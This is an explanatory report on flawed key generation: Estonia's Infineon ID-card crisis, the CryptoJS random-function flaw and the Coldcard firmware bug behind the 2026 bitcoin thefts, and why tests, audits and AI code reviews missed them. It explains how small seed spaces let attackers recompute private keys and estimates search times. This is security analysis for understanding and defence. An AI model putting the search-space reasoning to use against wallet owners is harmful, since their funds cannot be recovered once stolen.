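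An elliptic-curve key needs no secret primes. The private key is a random whole number, and the public key is a point on a curve. The chip calculates this point by adding a fixed starting point to itself as many times as the private key specifies, using a special rule for adding points. For example, take the curve

y² = x³ + 2x + 2,

where both sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by 17, and the starting point (5, 1). Adding this point to itself gives (6, 3), and adding (5, 1) once more gives (10, 6). A card with the private key 3 would therefore publish (10, 6).

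With such small numbers, an attacker can count the steps. Estonia chose the curve P-384, which has about 2^384 possible private keys, and no publicly known method can find the right one with today's computers. Infineon's flaw affected only the construction of primes, so the new keys did not have it. Cybernetica explains that Estonia chose P-384 because operating systems and applications supported it. Other curves had better security properties but too little software support.

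Estonia began updating cards remotely in March 2016 because older certificates contained a single non-standard bit. According to the University of Tartu notes, the bit did not affect security but would have made future versions of Chrome reject the certificates. A second round in 2017 replaced certificates that relied on an outdated hash function. The third round, for the Infineon flaw, replaced part of the card's software. The chip then generated an elliptic-curve key pair, and SK ID Solutions issued a certificate for the new public key.

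Much of the work was outside the card, where developers had to change card drivers, websites and the program for encrypting files. The signature software was mostly ready, because Mobile-ID, a similar service that keeps the keys on a phone's SIM card, had moved to elliptic curves some years earlier. The weak point was the update system, which nobody had designed to handle so many cards at once. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) says the main round of updates began on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems. For the first weekend after the suspension, the state reserved the system for people who needed the card for work, such as doctors and officials, and about 35,000 of them updated their cards.

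### Renewals and possible misuse

| Date | Affected cards updated so far |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2017, the day before the suspension | about 40,000 |
| 8 December 2017 | about 327,000 |
| 31 March 2018, the deadline | 494,000 |

On 1 April 2018, the state revoked the certificates of the almost 300,000 remaining cards, which stayed valid as identity and travel documents. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that the 494,000 updated cards were 95% of those used electronically. They were only about 62% of all affected cards, but most of the others had not been used electronically for a year. Almost six months after the Debian bug was disclosed, more than a quarter of the affected web servers still had a weak key. In Estonia, revocation ensured that no flawed key could pass a certificate check five months after the suspension, even if its owner had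 not updated the card.

RIA also says that, to its knowledge, nobody had abused the flaw. This is plausible but hard to verify, because a signature made with a calculated key is identical to a real one. SK ID Solutions logs the certificate checks that accompany signatures, so a forged signature might appear there, but only the card's owner could tell that it was forged. Decrypting a copied file would leave no entry in the log. The cost of breaking each key is better evidence than the absence of reports that misuse was rare.

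The flaw also cast doubt on documents signed before the crisis, because a forger might now produce contracts that looked years old. Cybernetica points out that legally binding signatures have dated confirmations, which can prove that a signature existed before the flaw became public. These confirmations protect well against later forgeries, but not against someone who found the flaw before the researchers did.

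The dates are less reliable evidence of when a person signed. Researchers at the University of Tartu reported in 2019 that anyone could replace a signature's confirmation with a newer one. By law, a signature made while its certificate is suspended is invalid, but if the suspension is later lifted, a new confirmation can make the signature look valid. Replacing the confirmation only makes a signature look newer, so it does not help anyone backdate a forgery.

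### The official review and the TalTech interviews

RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concludes that international notification systems and the vendors had failed Estonia, which learned of the flaw from the researchers instead. The June warnings weaken this conclusion. Gemalto may have said too little, but Austria's message arrived and RIA misjudged it. RIA's other recommendations have stronger support. It wanted the nearly 5,000 public and private services that used the card to accept other electronic identities as well, because most no longer had an acceptable paper alternative.

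RIA also commissioned researchers at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) to interview 41 experts who had worked on the crisis. Valtna-Dvořák analysed the resulting 32 interviews for a master's thesis and found that officials had largely improvised. Nobody was known to have broken a card, so officials treated the flaw as a risk that had not materialised and did not use the formal emergency plan. Improvisation worked because the people involved knew each other and worked long hours, and private companies offered to help. One interviewee questioned the point of emergency laws and exercises if officials then handled a real crisis differently.

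The interviews also showed that no single institution was in charge of electronic identity. The Police and Border Guard Board, under the interior ministry, issued the cards, while RIA, under the economics ministry, looked after the software and its security. Some interviewees wanted RIA to take overall responsibility. The interviews are good evidence of how the agencies worked together, but weaker evidence of how well they did, because the interviewees were largely judging their own work.

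### Parsovs's research on other faults

The cards' keys had another problem besides the Infineon flaw. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) analysed certificates from the public directory and found that some cards issued to different people had the same key. This was very unlikely to happen by chance, so he suspected that the manufacturer had generated keys outside the cards and copied them on.

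Cybernetica checked this for RIA by comparing the statistical properties of the cards' public keys, much as the Czech researchers had done to identify Infineon's. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, Cybernetica concluded that the keys of 74,581 cards were almost certainly generated outside the chip. These were older cards that had been updated at police service points. Cybernetica's Arne Ansper thought this was probably done to save time, since a chip can take minutes to generate an RSA key. The keys were not easy to calculate, but somebody could have copied them before they reached the cards. Ansper doubted that even a thorough investigation could establish whether anyone had.

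Parsovs also found certificates with a corrupted RSA modulus, and in one case the private key could be recovered as a result. A corrupted modulus is dangerous because it is usually no longer the product of two large primes. For example, a one-bit error can turn 2021, which is 43 × 47, into 2023, which is 7 × 17 × 17 and easier to factor. In a real key, an attacker may be able to divide out the small factors and be left with a single large prime, which completes the factorisation.

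*Estonian electronic identity card and its security challenges* (Parsovs, 2021) reviewed 18 years of the card's security incidents. Parsovs told the journalist Airika Harrik that the legally required security certification had been "just a formality", which let the state introduce new cards quickly but also let flaws through. Audits had missed the copied keys for five years. Arm replied that an audit only checks whether a process meets its requirements, and cannot find a fault in the requirements. This doesn't explain why the audits missed the copied keys, because the contract did require the chip to generate the keys.

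Harrik also reports that in 2012 officials discovered a flaw in all cards issued in 2011 and hid the details from the public. Arm said an attacker would have needed the physical card to exploit it. Despite these problems, Parsovs thinks the card has served Estonia remarkably well, with few documented cases of abuse.

### The dispute with Gemalto

The police board first claimed about €20 million from Gemalto over the Infineon flaw. Postimees reported that by the summer of 2018 the two sides were close to a settlement in which Gemalto would pay about €1.5 million. The newspaper thought the police had a weak case because Estonian officials had also received warnings in June. Gemalto also had not written the faulty code, although it had supplied cards that used it.

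In September 2018, the police broke off the talks and sued Gemalto over the keys generated outside the cards. They claimed €152 million, nearly four times the value of the whole card contract. ERR News' *Gemalto* reports that the company called the claim disproportionate and denied any breach of contract. Gemalto then sued the police. According to the University of Tartu, Gemalto agreed in 2021 to pay €2.2 million to settle the case.

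Gemalto also played down how widely it had used Infineon's library. In IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, a Gemalto spokeswoman says most of the company's products used its own library and only one national ID customer had Infineon's. But the flaw apparently affected at least one Gemalto product besides Estonia's cards. In Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017), Dan Cvrcek, the head of a security company, says he tested 11 of Gemalto's IDPrime.NET cards, issued from 2008 onwards, and found the flaw in all of them. If the oldest card generated its key when it was issued, the flaw existed four years before the earliest date the Czech researchers could confirm.

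### Austria, Spain and Slovakia

Austria acted first. In the letter that Postimees quotes, it says it had voided all certificates one provider had issued before 9 June 2017 and had informed the public. Estonia announced the flaw almost three months later and suspended its certificates almost five months later. But RIA describes Estonia as unique in how many services relied on digital identity, so shutting down the cards in June, before an update existed, would have caused far more disruption there than in Austria.

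In November 2017, after Estonia's suspension and several weeks after the researchers' announcement, Spanish police deactivated the certificates of electronic identity cards produced since April 2015, as they confirmed to IT Pro. The newspaper El Correo estimated that more than 17 million cards could be affected, over 20 times as many as in Estonia.

Slovakia's response was the least clear. The Czech researchers had checked identity documents from four countries and found the fingerprint in those from Estonia and Slovakia. In October 2017, when Estonia had already announced its plan to replace the keys, Ars Technica could not establish the status of the Slovak system. RIA later wrote that other countries had revoked their certificates, whereas Estonia had been able to suspend its certificates and let owners renew them. RIA gave no dates or numbers for Slovakia.

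Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president until 2016, told IT Pro that Estonia was transparent while other countries and organisations "remain silent about the very same flaw". This was not true of Austria, which said it had informed the public before Estonia did, or of Microsoft and Google, which had published advisories in October. The claim is more defensible if it refers to detail, since Estonia published the number of affected cards, their dates of issue and regular updates on the repair. It may also be true of some other countries on RIA's list of those with flawed identity documents, which includes Poland, Italy, Brazil and Malaysia. But Estonia also withheld information. When Ilves spoke, RIA had known for nine months about Parsovs's suspicion that some keys came from outside the cards, and it did not tell the public until May 2018.

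### What made the repair possible

Without a second algorithm on the chip, Estonia would have had to replace the cards. RIA acknowledges that the damage would have been much greater if the card had only one cryptographic library. However, a second algorithm from the same supplier is not a fully independent backup. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) lists an electromagnetic leak that a security company found in another Infineon library in 2024.

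The update system was just as important, because it let people renew their cards at home with a card reader many already owned. Estonia had built and tested it before the crisis, partly by luck. Such a system also needs protection, since anyone who controls it can change the software or keys on every card. The keys that came from outside the chip had reached the cards during an earlier round of updates at police offices.

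Estonia also knew who had the flawed keys. It could identify affected cards by their date of issue alone, and one authority had issued all the certificates and could suspend them together. Nobody had a comparable list of the people who used weak Debian keys for SSH, or of the owners of Juniper firewalls. However, suspending a certificate made a stolen or calculated key useless only on websites that checked whether the certificate was still valid.

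Time to prepare made these measures more effective. The researchers kept the factoring method secret for two months after they contacted RIA, and Estonia released its update software only five days before they published the method. Mobile-ID gave some people an alternative in the meantime, but it had only 160,000 users by December 2017.

In 2026, Estonia began issuing new cards made by Thales, which had by then bought Gemalto. Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* says that the cards' security software can be updated remotely. Remote updates help once somebody has found a flaw, but outsiders have had little opportunity to look for one. When Švenda examined the previous generation of cards in 2025, independent researchers could not get the source code, and could get sample cards only by signing an agreement that barred them from publishing their results.

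## Guessable cryptocurrency wallets made with CryptoJS and Coldcard

In 2026, thieves emptied thousands of cryptocurrency addresses because two random number generators had produced guessable keys. One was a function in CryptoJS, a JavaScript library that several wallet apps used. The other was included by mistake in the firmware of the Coldcard, a device that stores bitcoin keys. No authority can block cryptocurrency keys the way Estonia could suspend its flawed certificates all at once, so owners could protect their money only by moving it to a new wallet before a thief took it. The public learned of both flaws after the thefts had begun.

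### From a guessed key to an empty wallet

Bitcoin and similar currencies record all payments in a public ledger, which shows how much money each address holds. Software calculates an address from a public key, and anyone with the matching private key can sign a payment from that address. A wallet stores keys rather than coins. Donnelly compares the Coldcard to a vault that holds a copy of a combination in *How the Coldcard Hack Happened*. The device's PIN, security chips and lack of a network connection protect the copy, but they cannot stop somebody from calculating the same combination on another computer.

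An attacker can also use the ledger to check guesses, by calculating the address for a candidate private key and seeing whether it holds money. As with an RSA modulus, this requires no contact with the owner. Because the ledger lists everyone's addresses, one search through the output of a faulty generator can find many victims. A weak wallet key gives immediate access to the money, whereas an attacker with a weak Debian key still had to log in to a server and find something worth stealing. No bank can reverse a payment made with the stolen key.

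Most wallets derive all their keys from one seed, which they show to the owner as a recovery phrase. Under a common standard, BIP-39, the phrase has 12 or 24 words from a list of 2,048. Each word encodes 11 bits, so 12 words encode 132. Four of these bits only help to detect copying errors, so the phrase can hold up to 128 bits of entropy. A 24-word phrase can hold up to 256. But the words only encode a number from the software's random number generator. If that generator is faulty, the phrase still has the right length and passes the error check.

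In 2023, researchers found a similar flaw in `bx seed`, a command in the Libbitcoin programming tools. It generated wallet seeds from at most 2^32 starting values (about 4.3 billion), which an attacker making a million guesses per second could try in about 72 minutes. The researchers named the case Milk Sad, after the first two words of a phrase the command could produce. Libbitcoin's developers disputed the finding because, as the researchers understood them, the documentation warned clearly enough against using the command for real wallets. The researchers disagreed. The warning was of little use to people whose wallets came from software or instructions that relied on the command, since they had no reason to read its documentation.

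### The CryptoJS random function

CryptoJS provides standard encryption and hashing functions for programs written in JavaScript, the language of web pages and many phone apps. Its `CryptoJS.lib.WordArray.random()` function returns as many random bytes as a program requests. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure generation of random numbers In cryptojs* explains that this function did not use a secure source of randomness before version 4.0.0. It took its seed from `Math.random`, JavaScript's general-purpose random function, and expanded it with a variant of a multiply-with-carry generator. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-71851, first appeared in release 3.1.2-4 and remained in nearly every later 3.x release.

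Math.random is good enough for games and animations, where nobody gains much by predicting the next number. The JavaScript standard does not require it to withstand an attacker. Multiply-with-carry does not add any unpredictability either. A small version of the method works with single digits. It multiplies the current digit by 7 and adds a carry. The last digit of the result becomes the next output, and the rest becomes the new carry. Starting from the digit 3 and the carry 1, the steps are:

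- 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, which gives the digit 2 and the carry 2
- 7 × 2 + 2 = 16, which gives the digit 6 and the carry 1
- 7 × 6 + 1 = 43, which gives the digit 3 and the carry 4

Anyone who starts from 3 and 1 gets the same arbitrary-looking digits: 2, 6, 3. The carry can only be between 0 and 6, so there are 10 × 7 = 70 possible starting points and at most 70 different sequences, however many digits a program requests.

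CryptoJS worked with much larger numbers but had the same limitation. According to Fluid Attacks, a program that requested 128 bits, enough for a 12-word phrase, received one of only about 2^39 possible results. A program that requested 256 bits received one of about 2^47.

| Bits requested | Possible results | Time to test all of them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 550 billion (2^39) | about 6 days |
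| 256 | about 141 trillion (2^47) | about 4.5 years |

A thousand machines would cut the longer search to less than two days. Choosing 24 words instead of 12 should have multiplied the number of possible seeds by 2^128, but with CryptoJS the increase was only about 256-fold, so the longer phrase added very little security.

Browser wallets had already had a similar problem. Unciphered's *Randstorm* describes how BitcoinJS, an early library for Bitcoin apps, adopted random number code from the JSBN library. The code tried to collect entropy from the browser through a nonstandard property, which left it dependent on Math.random. BitcoinJS stopped using JSBN in March 2014, but other projects had incorporated its code and kept generating weak wallets into 2015. Unciphered quotes a 2009 paper by Stark, Hamburg and Boneh that warned that Math.random "cannot be trusted as the only source of entropy".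 CryptoJS introduced its own function based on Math.random at about the time BitcoinJS stopped using JSBN.

### Ill Bloom

Coinspect, a blockchain security company, noticed a series of wallet thefts and in July 2026 named it Ill Bloom. In August it identified the CryptoJS function as the cause. The Hacker News' *CryptoJS Weak RNG Behind $5.7 Million in Drains* (2026) reports that Coinspect confirmed that five wallet apps had used the function to generate recovery phrases. Coinspect traced about $5.7 million in thefts to two sweeps since late May. The total could be higher, because Coinspect could count only the transfers it recognised in the public ledger.

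The weakness in all five apps came from one function, much as the weakness in Canon and Fujifilm printers came from one cryptographic module. Each developer requested 128 or 256 random bits from a cryptographic library and received a result of the right length. Someone who split their money between two of these apps to limit the damage from a fault in one could have lost both wallets to the same search.

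Users of an app that has since moved to CryptoJS 4.0.0 or later may still be at risk, because their old phrases remain guessable, even if imported into another app. Coinspect counted only the five apps it could confirm, so other developers may have used the function too.

### How a software generator replaced the Coldcard's hardware

Coinkite, a Canadian company, makes the Coldcard, a hardware wallet that handles only bitcoin. Fortune (2026) puts its share of the hardware-wallet market at less than 2%. Many of its buyers chose it for security. Owners can use the device without connecting it to a computer, by transferring transactions on a memory card. Citadel21's *The Paranoid Wallet* recalls that Coinkite's co-founder, who goes by NVK, said on a podcast in February 2021 that this kept out remote attackers even if they knew of a vulnerability. The next month, Coinkite released firmware that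 generated seeds an attacker could guess without accessing the device.

Before the change, the Coldcard took its seeds from a hardware random number generator in its main chip. In early 2021, Coinkite replaced its elliptic-curve code with libsecp256k1, the library that Bitcoin's main software uses. This was sensible because many more people had examined libsecp256k1. The Coldcard's firmware is built on MicroPython, a version of the Python language for small devices, so Coinkite added another library, libNgU, to connect MicroPython to libsecp256k1. LibNgU also had a random number function, and the developers switched seed generation to it. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) describes three steps that disconnected the new function from the hardware generator.

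The Coldcard flaw began with a MicroPython setting called MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG, which determines which of two versions of the function rng_get goes into the firmware. One version reads the chip's hardware generator. The other, selected by setting the value to zero, uses Yasmarang, a small general-purpose pseudorandom number generator. Coinkite had written its own code for the hardware generator and needed neither version, so it set the value to zero, believing this would leave out both.

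LibNgU had a safeguard against this, which was supposed to stop the build with an error if there was no hardware generator. However, it checked only whether the setting was defined, and Coinkite had defined it as zero. Checking the value would have caught the mistake.

In the last step, a program called the linker joined the separately compiled parts of the firmware and connected each function call to a function of that name. *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by the financial technology company Block, found that Coinkite's hardware code used other names for its functions. MicroPython's software version was the only rng_get available, so the linker used it. The linker gave no warning because the function had exactly the form that libNgU expected.

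The finished firmware also contained Coinkite's hardware code, which some less important features used. Earlier reviews confirmed that this code was present but did not check whether seed generation used it. The developer who wrote Coinkite's account had relied on "a PRNG that I didn't know was actually in the source code base". MicroPython had contained Yasmarang since 2018, but the Coldcard did not use it to generate seeds until the 2021 change.

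Yasmarang took its starting values from the chip's serial number and clocks, both of which the Internet's 2005 guidance on randomness had described as guessable. LibNgU then combined the output with that of a second Yasmarang generator, but this did not make the result harder to guess, because the second generator's starting values were constants in the published code. For example, combining the bits 1011 with the fixed bits 0110, by writing 1 wherever they differ, gives 1101. The 16 possible four-bit inputs still produce only 16 possible results.

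Two built-in tests also failed to detect the fault, because almost any pseudorandom generator passes them. One rejected random numbers that repeated immediately, and the other required a seed to contain at least five different byte values. The firmware then hashed the result, which made the seeds look random but could not increase the number of possible seeds.

Block dates the first affected release, 4.0.0, to 17 March 2021. Coinkite's list of affected versions starts with 4.0.1, and its later postmortem gives the date as 29 March. According to Coinkite's *CURRENT SECURITY STATUS*, a page that tracks the incident, firmware 4.0.0 also introduced reproducible builds, which let anyone confirm that the released firmware matches the published source code. This protects owners against a secretly altered release, but it could not help here because the mistake was in the published source.

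### How many seeds were possible

The flaw affected Coldcard Mk2 and Mk3 devices running firmware versions 4.0 up to 4.1.9. It also affected every Mk4, Mk5 and the larger Q until Coinkite released a repair in 2026. The later models had some extra protection. When Coinkite introduced the Mk4 in March 2022, it added random data from two separate security chips, which it describes as "a backup to a backup". But Block found that the firmware hashed this data and kept only 32 bits of the result.

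Coinkite and Block published quite different estimates of the remaining entropy. Both of Block's columns assume that the attacker knows the chip's serial number and how many times the firmware had already called the generator.

| Models | Coinkite's estimate | Block, clock readings known | Block, clock readings unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk2 and Mk3 | about 40 bits | 0 bits | less than 40.7 bits |
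| Mk4, Mk5 and Q | about 72 bits | at most 32 bits | less than 73.3 bits |

The intended strength was at least 128 bits. An estimate of 0 bits means only one seed is possible, so an attacker with all of this information would not have to guess.

Coinkite's figures are close to Block's last column, so the two companies seem to disagree more about what an attacker knows than about the code. Block says its upper limit for the later models is deliberately loose because it treats every combination of clock readings as equally likely. The readings all depend on how long the device has been running, so they are related, and an attacker may be able to narrow them down. For the older models, Block's estimate falls to about 16 bits if one of the clocks always starts in the same state.

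The assumptions matter most for owners of the later models. At a million guesses per second, trying 2^72 candidates would take about 150 million years, while 2^32 would take 72 minutes. These owners' safety depends mainly on how hard it is for an attacker to guess the clocks' state. Neither estimate settles this, because Coinkite called its figures preliminary and Block had not tested an attack on real devices when it published. The lower estimate is the safer guide for an owner deciding whether to move money, since moving it costs little compared with the full balance the owner could lose by waiting.

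According to Block, the random function that supplied wallet seeds also generated one-off private keys that owners could print on paper, passwords for the device's notes feature, and temporary keys that protected a wallet while an owner copied it to another device. A weak key for a printed wallet directly exposes the money in it, whereas a weak temporary key helps only an attacker who has captured the encrypted copy.

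### The thefts of July 2026

The thefts began on 29 July 2026. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reports that some Coldcard owners found their money gone the next day. In the first wave, attackers took 1,082.65 bitcoin from 1,196 addresses within 41 minutes, according to ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. The stolen bitcoin was worth about $70.2 million at the time. More waves followed, and the published totals changed repeatedly.

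| Count | Bitcoin | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, from ThaiCERT | 1,082.65 | 1,196 |
| Several waves, from Trezor | about 1,367 | about 4,585 |
| Four waves, from Fortune on 3 August | about 1,816 | over 5,200 |
| Galaxy Research's total, from CoinLab in November | 1,778.84 | over 8,600 |

The last row shows the latest count, from CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026), which presents it alongside Coinkite's 18-page report on the incident. The amount would have been worth about $115 million at the price on the day of the first wave. It is slightly lower than the earlier figure from Fortune (2026), even though the new count covers many more addresses, so the two counts cannot be based on the same set of transfers.

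If the latest total includes the whole first wave, that wave accounted for 61% of the stolen bitcoin but only about 14% of the affected addresses. The average theft per address was 0.9 bitcoin in the first wave and less than 0.1 afterwards. The first attackers apparently knew which addresses held the most money, which suggests they had worked out the keys in advance. The later waves may have involved other people. Trezor, a competing manufacturer, reports that Galaxy thought the third wave might have had a different attacker from the first two.

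Block and other researchers independently found the cause on 30 July, and Block published its analysis that day because thieves were already using the flaw. The researchers who discovered Infineon's flaw, by contrast, gave the company eight months before publishing. Block's early publication probably helped new attackers as well as owners, but without it owners would have had no reason to move their money while the first attackers kept stealing. It also corrected Coinkite's first advisory, which covered only the Mk3. Block told Coinkite that the analysis had found problems beyond those in the advisory.

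Investigators connected the thefts to the Coldcard indirectly. A bitcoin address does not reveal what software generated its key, and the Coldcard's weak keys have no fingerprint like the one in Infineon's RSA keys. Galaxy analysed the pattern of the transfers, and owners who reported losses said they had used a Coldcard. GajShield, a security vendor, fairly objected in the first days that nobody had publicly regenerated a victim's seed and shown that it led to one of the emptied addresses. The case became much stronger when Coinkite, which had the most to lose by admitting it, accepted that attackers had regenerated its customers' keys. Its admission still does not prove that every address in Galaxy's count belonged to a Coldcard owner.

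The number of victims is also uncertain. By 18 November, Coinkite had matched 300 reports of losses to 242 customer accounts, or about 0.2% of its estimated users. The company says the true number is probably higher, because it does not hold customers' money and hears of a theft only if the owner reports it. The 8,600 addresses do not give the number of victims either, since one wallet can have many addresses. No one has published a breakdown of the losses by model, so the thefts cannot confirm Coinkite's higher estimate for the Mk4, Mk5 and Q.

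In its postmortem, Coinkite asks whoever holds the bitcoin to return it. CoinLab reports that the company had not decided on compensation by late November and that customers had brought a class action in Ontario.

### Dice, passphrases and multiple signatures

Some owners had added randomness by rolling dice when they set up the device. A fair die gives about 2.58 bits per roll, so 50 rolls give about 129. The firmware mixed the rolls into the seed, so unpredictable rolls protected it even though the device's own contribution was weak. Coinkite considers such a seed safe from this flaw if the owner made at least 50 fair, independent rolls and never recorded or revealed them. Owners who made fewer rolls, or are unsure, should move their money.

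A strong passphrase also helped, but less. BIP-39 lets the owner add a passphrase, which the wallet combines with the recovery phrase to derive its keys, so an attacker who has guessed the seed must guess the passphrase as well. However, people tend to choose guessable passphrases, and an owner who forgets the passphrase loses access to the money. The seed remains weak in any case, and Coinkite advises even owners with strong passphrases to replace it as soon as practical.

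Multisignature wallets require signatures from several keys, for example any two out of three. They protected owners who had spread the keys across different makes of device. If only one of the three keys came from an affected Coldcard and the other two came from sound devices, an attacker could calculate one key but needed two. If two came from affected Coldcards, the attacker could calculate both. Using several Coldcards protected against the loss or theft of one device, but not against a firmware flaw they all shared. Block warns that a multisignature wallet is still at risk if all its devices are vulnerable.

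Moving the same recovery phrase to another brand of wallet does not help. A seed generated on Coldcard firmware 3.2.2 or earlier is sound, even if the owner updated the device later, because those versions still used the hardware generator. The first-generation Mk1 never ran the faulty firmware.

### The repair

By 31 July, Coinkite had released corrected firmware for all affected models. The developers removed Yasmarang from the firmware and added a check that stops the build unless rng_get comes from the hardware code. Current firmware for the Mk4, Mk5 and Q also requires the owner to contribute randomness to a new seed, with 50 dice rolls, 128 coin flips or at least 65 key presses at irregular times, so new seeds should still be hard to guess if the device's generator fails again. Dice and coins offer better assurance because their possible outcomes are easy to count, while the unpredictability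 of key presses depends on how the owner types and how precisely the device times each press.

Independent reviewers then checked parts of the repair. One observed an Mk4's chip while it generated a 32-byte seed and saw eight four-byte readings from the hardware generator, which account for the whole seed. The same test on the faulty firmware would presumably have shown that seed generation never used the hardware generator. In October, the company Keylabs confirmed that four firmware versions contained the repair. Coinkite notes that these checks were not a complete audit.

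As with the Debian bug, the update left existing keys weak, so owners have to generate a new seed on corrected firmware and send their money to the new wallet. Those who haven't are still exposed, and wallet keys, unlike certificates, have no expiry date that would prompt owners to replace them.

### AI reviews before and after the thefts

A few weeks before the thefts, Coinkite searched its code for security problems using an AI model that it calls one of the best available. The company says the model found neither this bug nor anything else serious. Coinkite tried again after the thefts, and its *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* reports that the AI systems Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 also failed to find the bug. According to CoinLab, Coinkite's postmortem lists at least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026 that missed the flaw, including one with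 an AI security tool.

Some users reported the opposite. In *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*, wublock relays claims that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, found the faulty random number generation in about 8 minutes and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 found it in about 20. Nobody had independently reproduced these results, and the users had not fully disclosed which code version they used or how they set up the models.

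These accounts can both be true, because the tasks may have been very different. After 30 July, anyone testing a model knew that the Coldcard had a serious flaw in how it generated seeds. A model given this hint has much less code to examine than one searching the whole firmware for any security problem. A model with web search could simply have read Block's analysis. Human researchers benefited from the same hint. Block's engineers found the cause within a day of the first reports, although reviewers had missed it for years.

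A reviewer can see the mistake only by reading Coinkite's settings together with the code of libNgU and MicroPython, which are separate projects. An AI model that received only Coinkite's own code could not have followed the call to the wrong generator. Coinkite now advises other companies to test whether their AI reviews catch mistakes that span separate projects, but it has not said exactly what code and instructions it gave the models. It also has an interest in showing that the bug was hard to find, while users who tried a model without success had less reason to post about it.

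The users' claims are therefore weak evidence that an AI review would have prevented the thefts. Coinkite's earlier review is better evidence of what happens in ordinary practice, because nobody involved knew what to look for. But it was only one review by one unnamed model, which might have found the bug with other instructions or more of the code.

There is even less evidence about how the thieves found the flaw. Coinkite first wrote that it had to assume someone had used AI to find it in the company's public code. According to CoinLab, Coinkite's November postmortem offers no evidence for this and says it is unknown who the thieves were or how they found the flaw. Better AI tools might explain why the thefts happened in 2026 and not earlier, but the faulty code had been public for more than five years, and a careful human reader could also have found the mistake.

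## Why the flaws stayed hidden and what exposed them

Most of these flaws existed for years before anyone reported them, although many of the products had passed tests, reviews or certification. The table adds two cases from 2026, the file-transfer program CompleteFTP and the Indian certification authority eMudhra.

| Component | Years from introduction to disclosure | Remaining search space | Keys affected | Found by | Known harm |
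|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's OpenSSL | about 2 (2006–2008) | 32,767 to 294,912 keys of each type and size | total unknown; 751 of 51,838 web servers in one survey | a Debian developer, by accident | no attacks reported at disclosure |
| Network devices | start unknown (disclosed 2012) | varies; 27 seeds in one laboratory test | 64,081 web hosts with factored keys in one scan | two research groups | none documented |
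| Infineon's RSA library | at least 5 (2012–2017) | up to 2^34 guesses for a 2048-bit key | about 760,000 confirmed; tens of millions estimated | university researchers | none known |
| CryptoJS | about 12 (2014–2026) | 2^39 or 2^47 | unknown; five wallet apps confirmed | a security company, after thefts | about $5.7 million stolen |
| Coldcard | about 5 (2021–2026) | about 2^40 or fewer on older models; disputed on newer ones (2^32 to 2^73) | unknown; over 8,600 addresses emptied | researchers, after thefts | about 1,779 bitcoin stolen |
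| CompleteFTP | over 9 (2016–2026) | about 2^40 for DSA keys; RSA keys need no search | 677 recovered | researchers searching a key collection | none reported |
| eMudhra | 1.5 (2025–2026) | 255 | 8 authority keys | an independent researcher | no confirmed misuse |

Only the wallet flaws are confirmed to have caused losses, partly because cryptocurrency ledgers are public and owners notice when their money is gone. A login with a calculated SSH key looks just like one by the owner, so the other entries in the last column are weak evidence that nobody exploited those flaws.

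An attacker can use one list of candidates against every victim of the Debian or CryptoJS flaw, but has to run a separate computation for each Infineon key. The Coldcard flaw is harder to classify because the seeds also depended on each chip's serial number.

Some flaws, such as Infineon's and primes that are too close together, are visible in a single public key. Böck calculates that Fermat's method, which broke the printer keys, can factor a 2048-bit key within 100 rounds if roughly the upper halves of its two primes are identical. Detecting Debian keys requires a list of weak keys, and detecting shared primes requires a large pool of keys to compare. The Coldcard's seeds have no known pattern, which helps explain why thieves exposed the flaw before researchers did.

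Flaws that left a small search space were not always discovered early. eMudhra's keys were by far the easiest to guess, but nobody reported them for almost 18 months. People discovered Debian's flaw sooner than most because they kept finding identical keys.

### What tests and reviews missed

A functional test typically generates a key, signs a message and checks the signature, all of which work with a weak key. Statistical tests can't detect a guessable seed either, because the output still looks random. But they catch cruder faults if the sample is large enough, as *DROIDCCT* showed. For this study, Google added a one-second test to a security check that already ran on Android phones. From March to May 2024, it collected 1.5 trillion results from about 600 million devices. The researchers extracted random numbers from these results, grouped them by device model and type of number, and ran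 standard randomness tests on about 113,000 groups.

A group counted as failed only if a result with a probability below one in a billion occurred at least twice, because the tests produced 1.8 billion probabilities and one or two would fall below that threshold by chance. Only 42 groups failed. On one MediaTek chip, some byte values appeared much more often than others, but the imbalance became clear only after about 12,000 bytes. A wallet seed has 16 or 32 bytes, so a test of one seed could not have revealed even this crude fault.

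Some of the failures involved k, the secret number used to make each signature in DSA and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA. The researchers could calculate k because they had given the phones a fixed private key for part of the test. An outsider who sees only ordinary signatures can't calculate it, and the private keys that phones generate themselves never leave secure storage.

Code reviews failed in a different way. Earlier reviewers of the Coldcard confirmed that its firmware contained good code for the hardware generator, but not that seed generation used it. In CompleteFTP, the unused code was the faulty code. Researchers who suspected the program of making weak keys generated some with a trial version and found them sound. They then found the faulty function in that same version, a newer release that still contained the old code but never ran it. In both cases, a reviewer had to trace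 which code supplied the random numbers.

### What certification covers

FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which can be chips, programs or complete devices. A laboratory checks that a module implements approved algorithms correctly by feeding it prescribed inputs and comparing the results with known answers. It also examines how the module controls access to keys and, at the higher of the standard's four levels, how well it resists tampering. The module must also test itself in use, for example by signing with a new key pair and rejecting a random number that repeats the previous one. Weak keys pass the signing test, and the Coldcard's faulty generator passed a similar check for repeats.

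Common Criteria is an international scheme in which the manufacturer states what a product protects and against which threats, and a laboratory evaluates that claim. At higher levels, the laboratory sees more of the design and tries more attacks itself. The certificate applies to a particular version and configuration.

Neither scheme guarantees that every key is unpredictable. Infineon's hardware random number generator was sound and its library produced primes of the right length, so each would have passed a separate test. To notice the flaw, an evaluator would have had to ask how many different primes the library's formula could produce.

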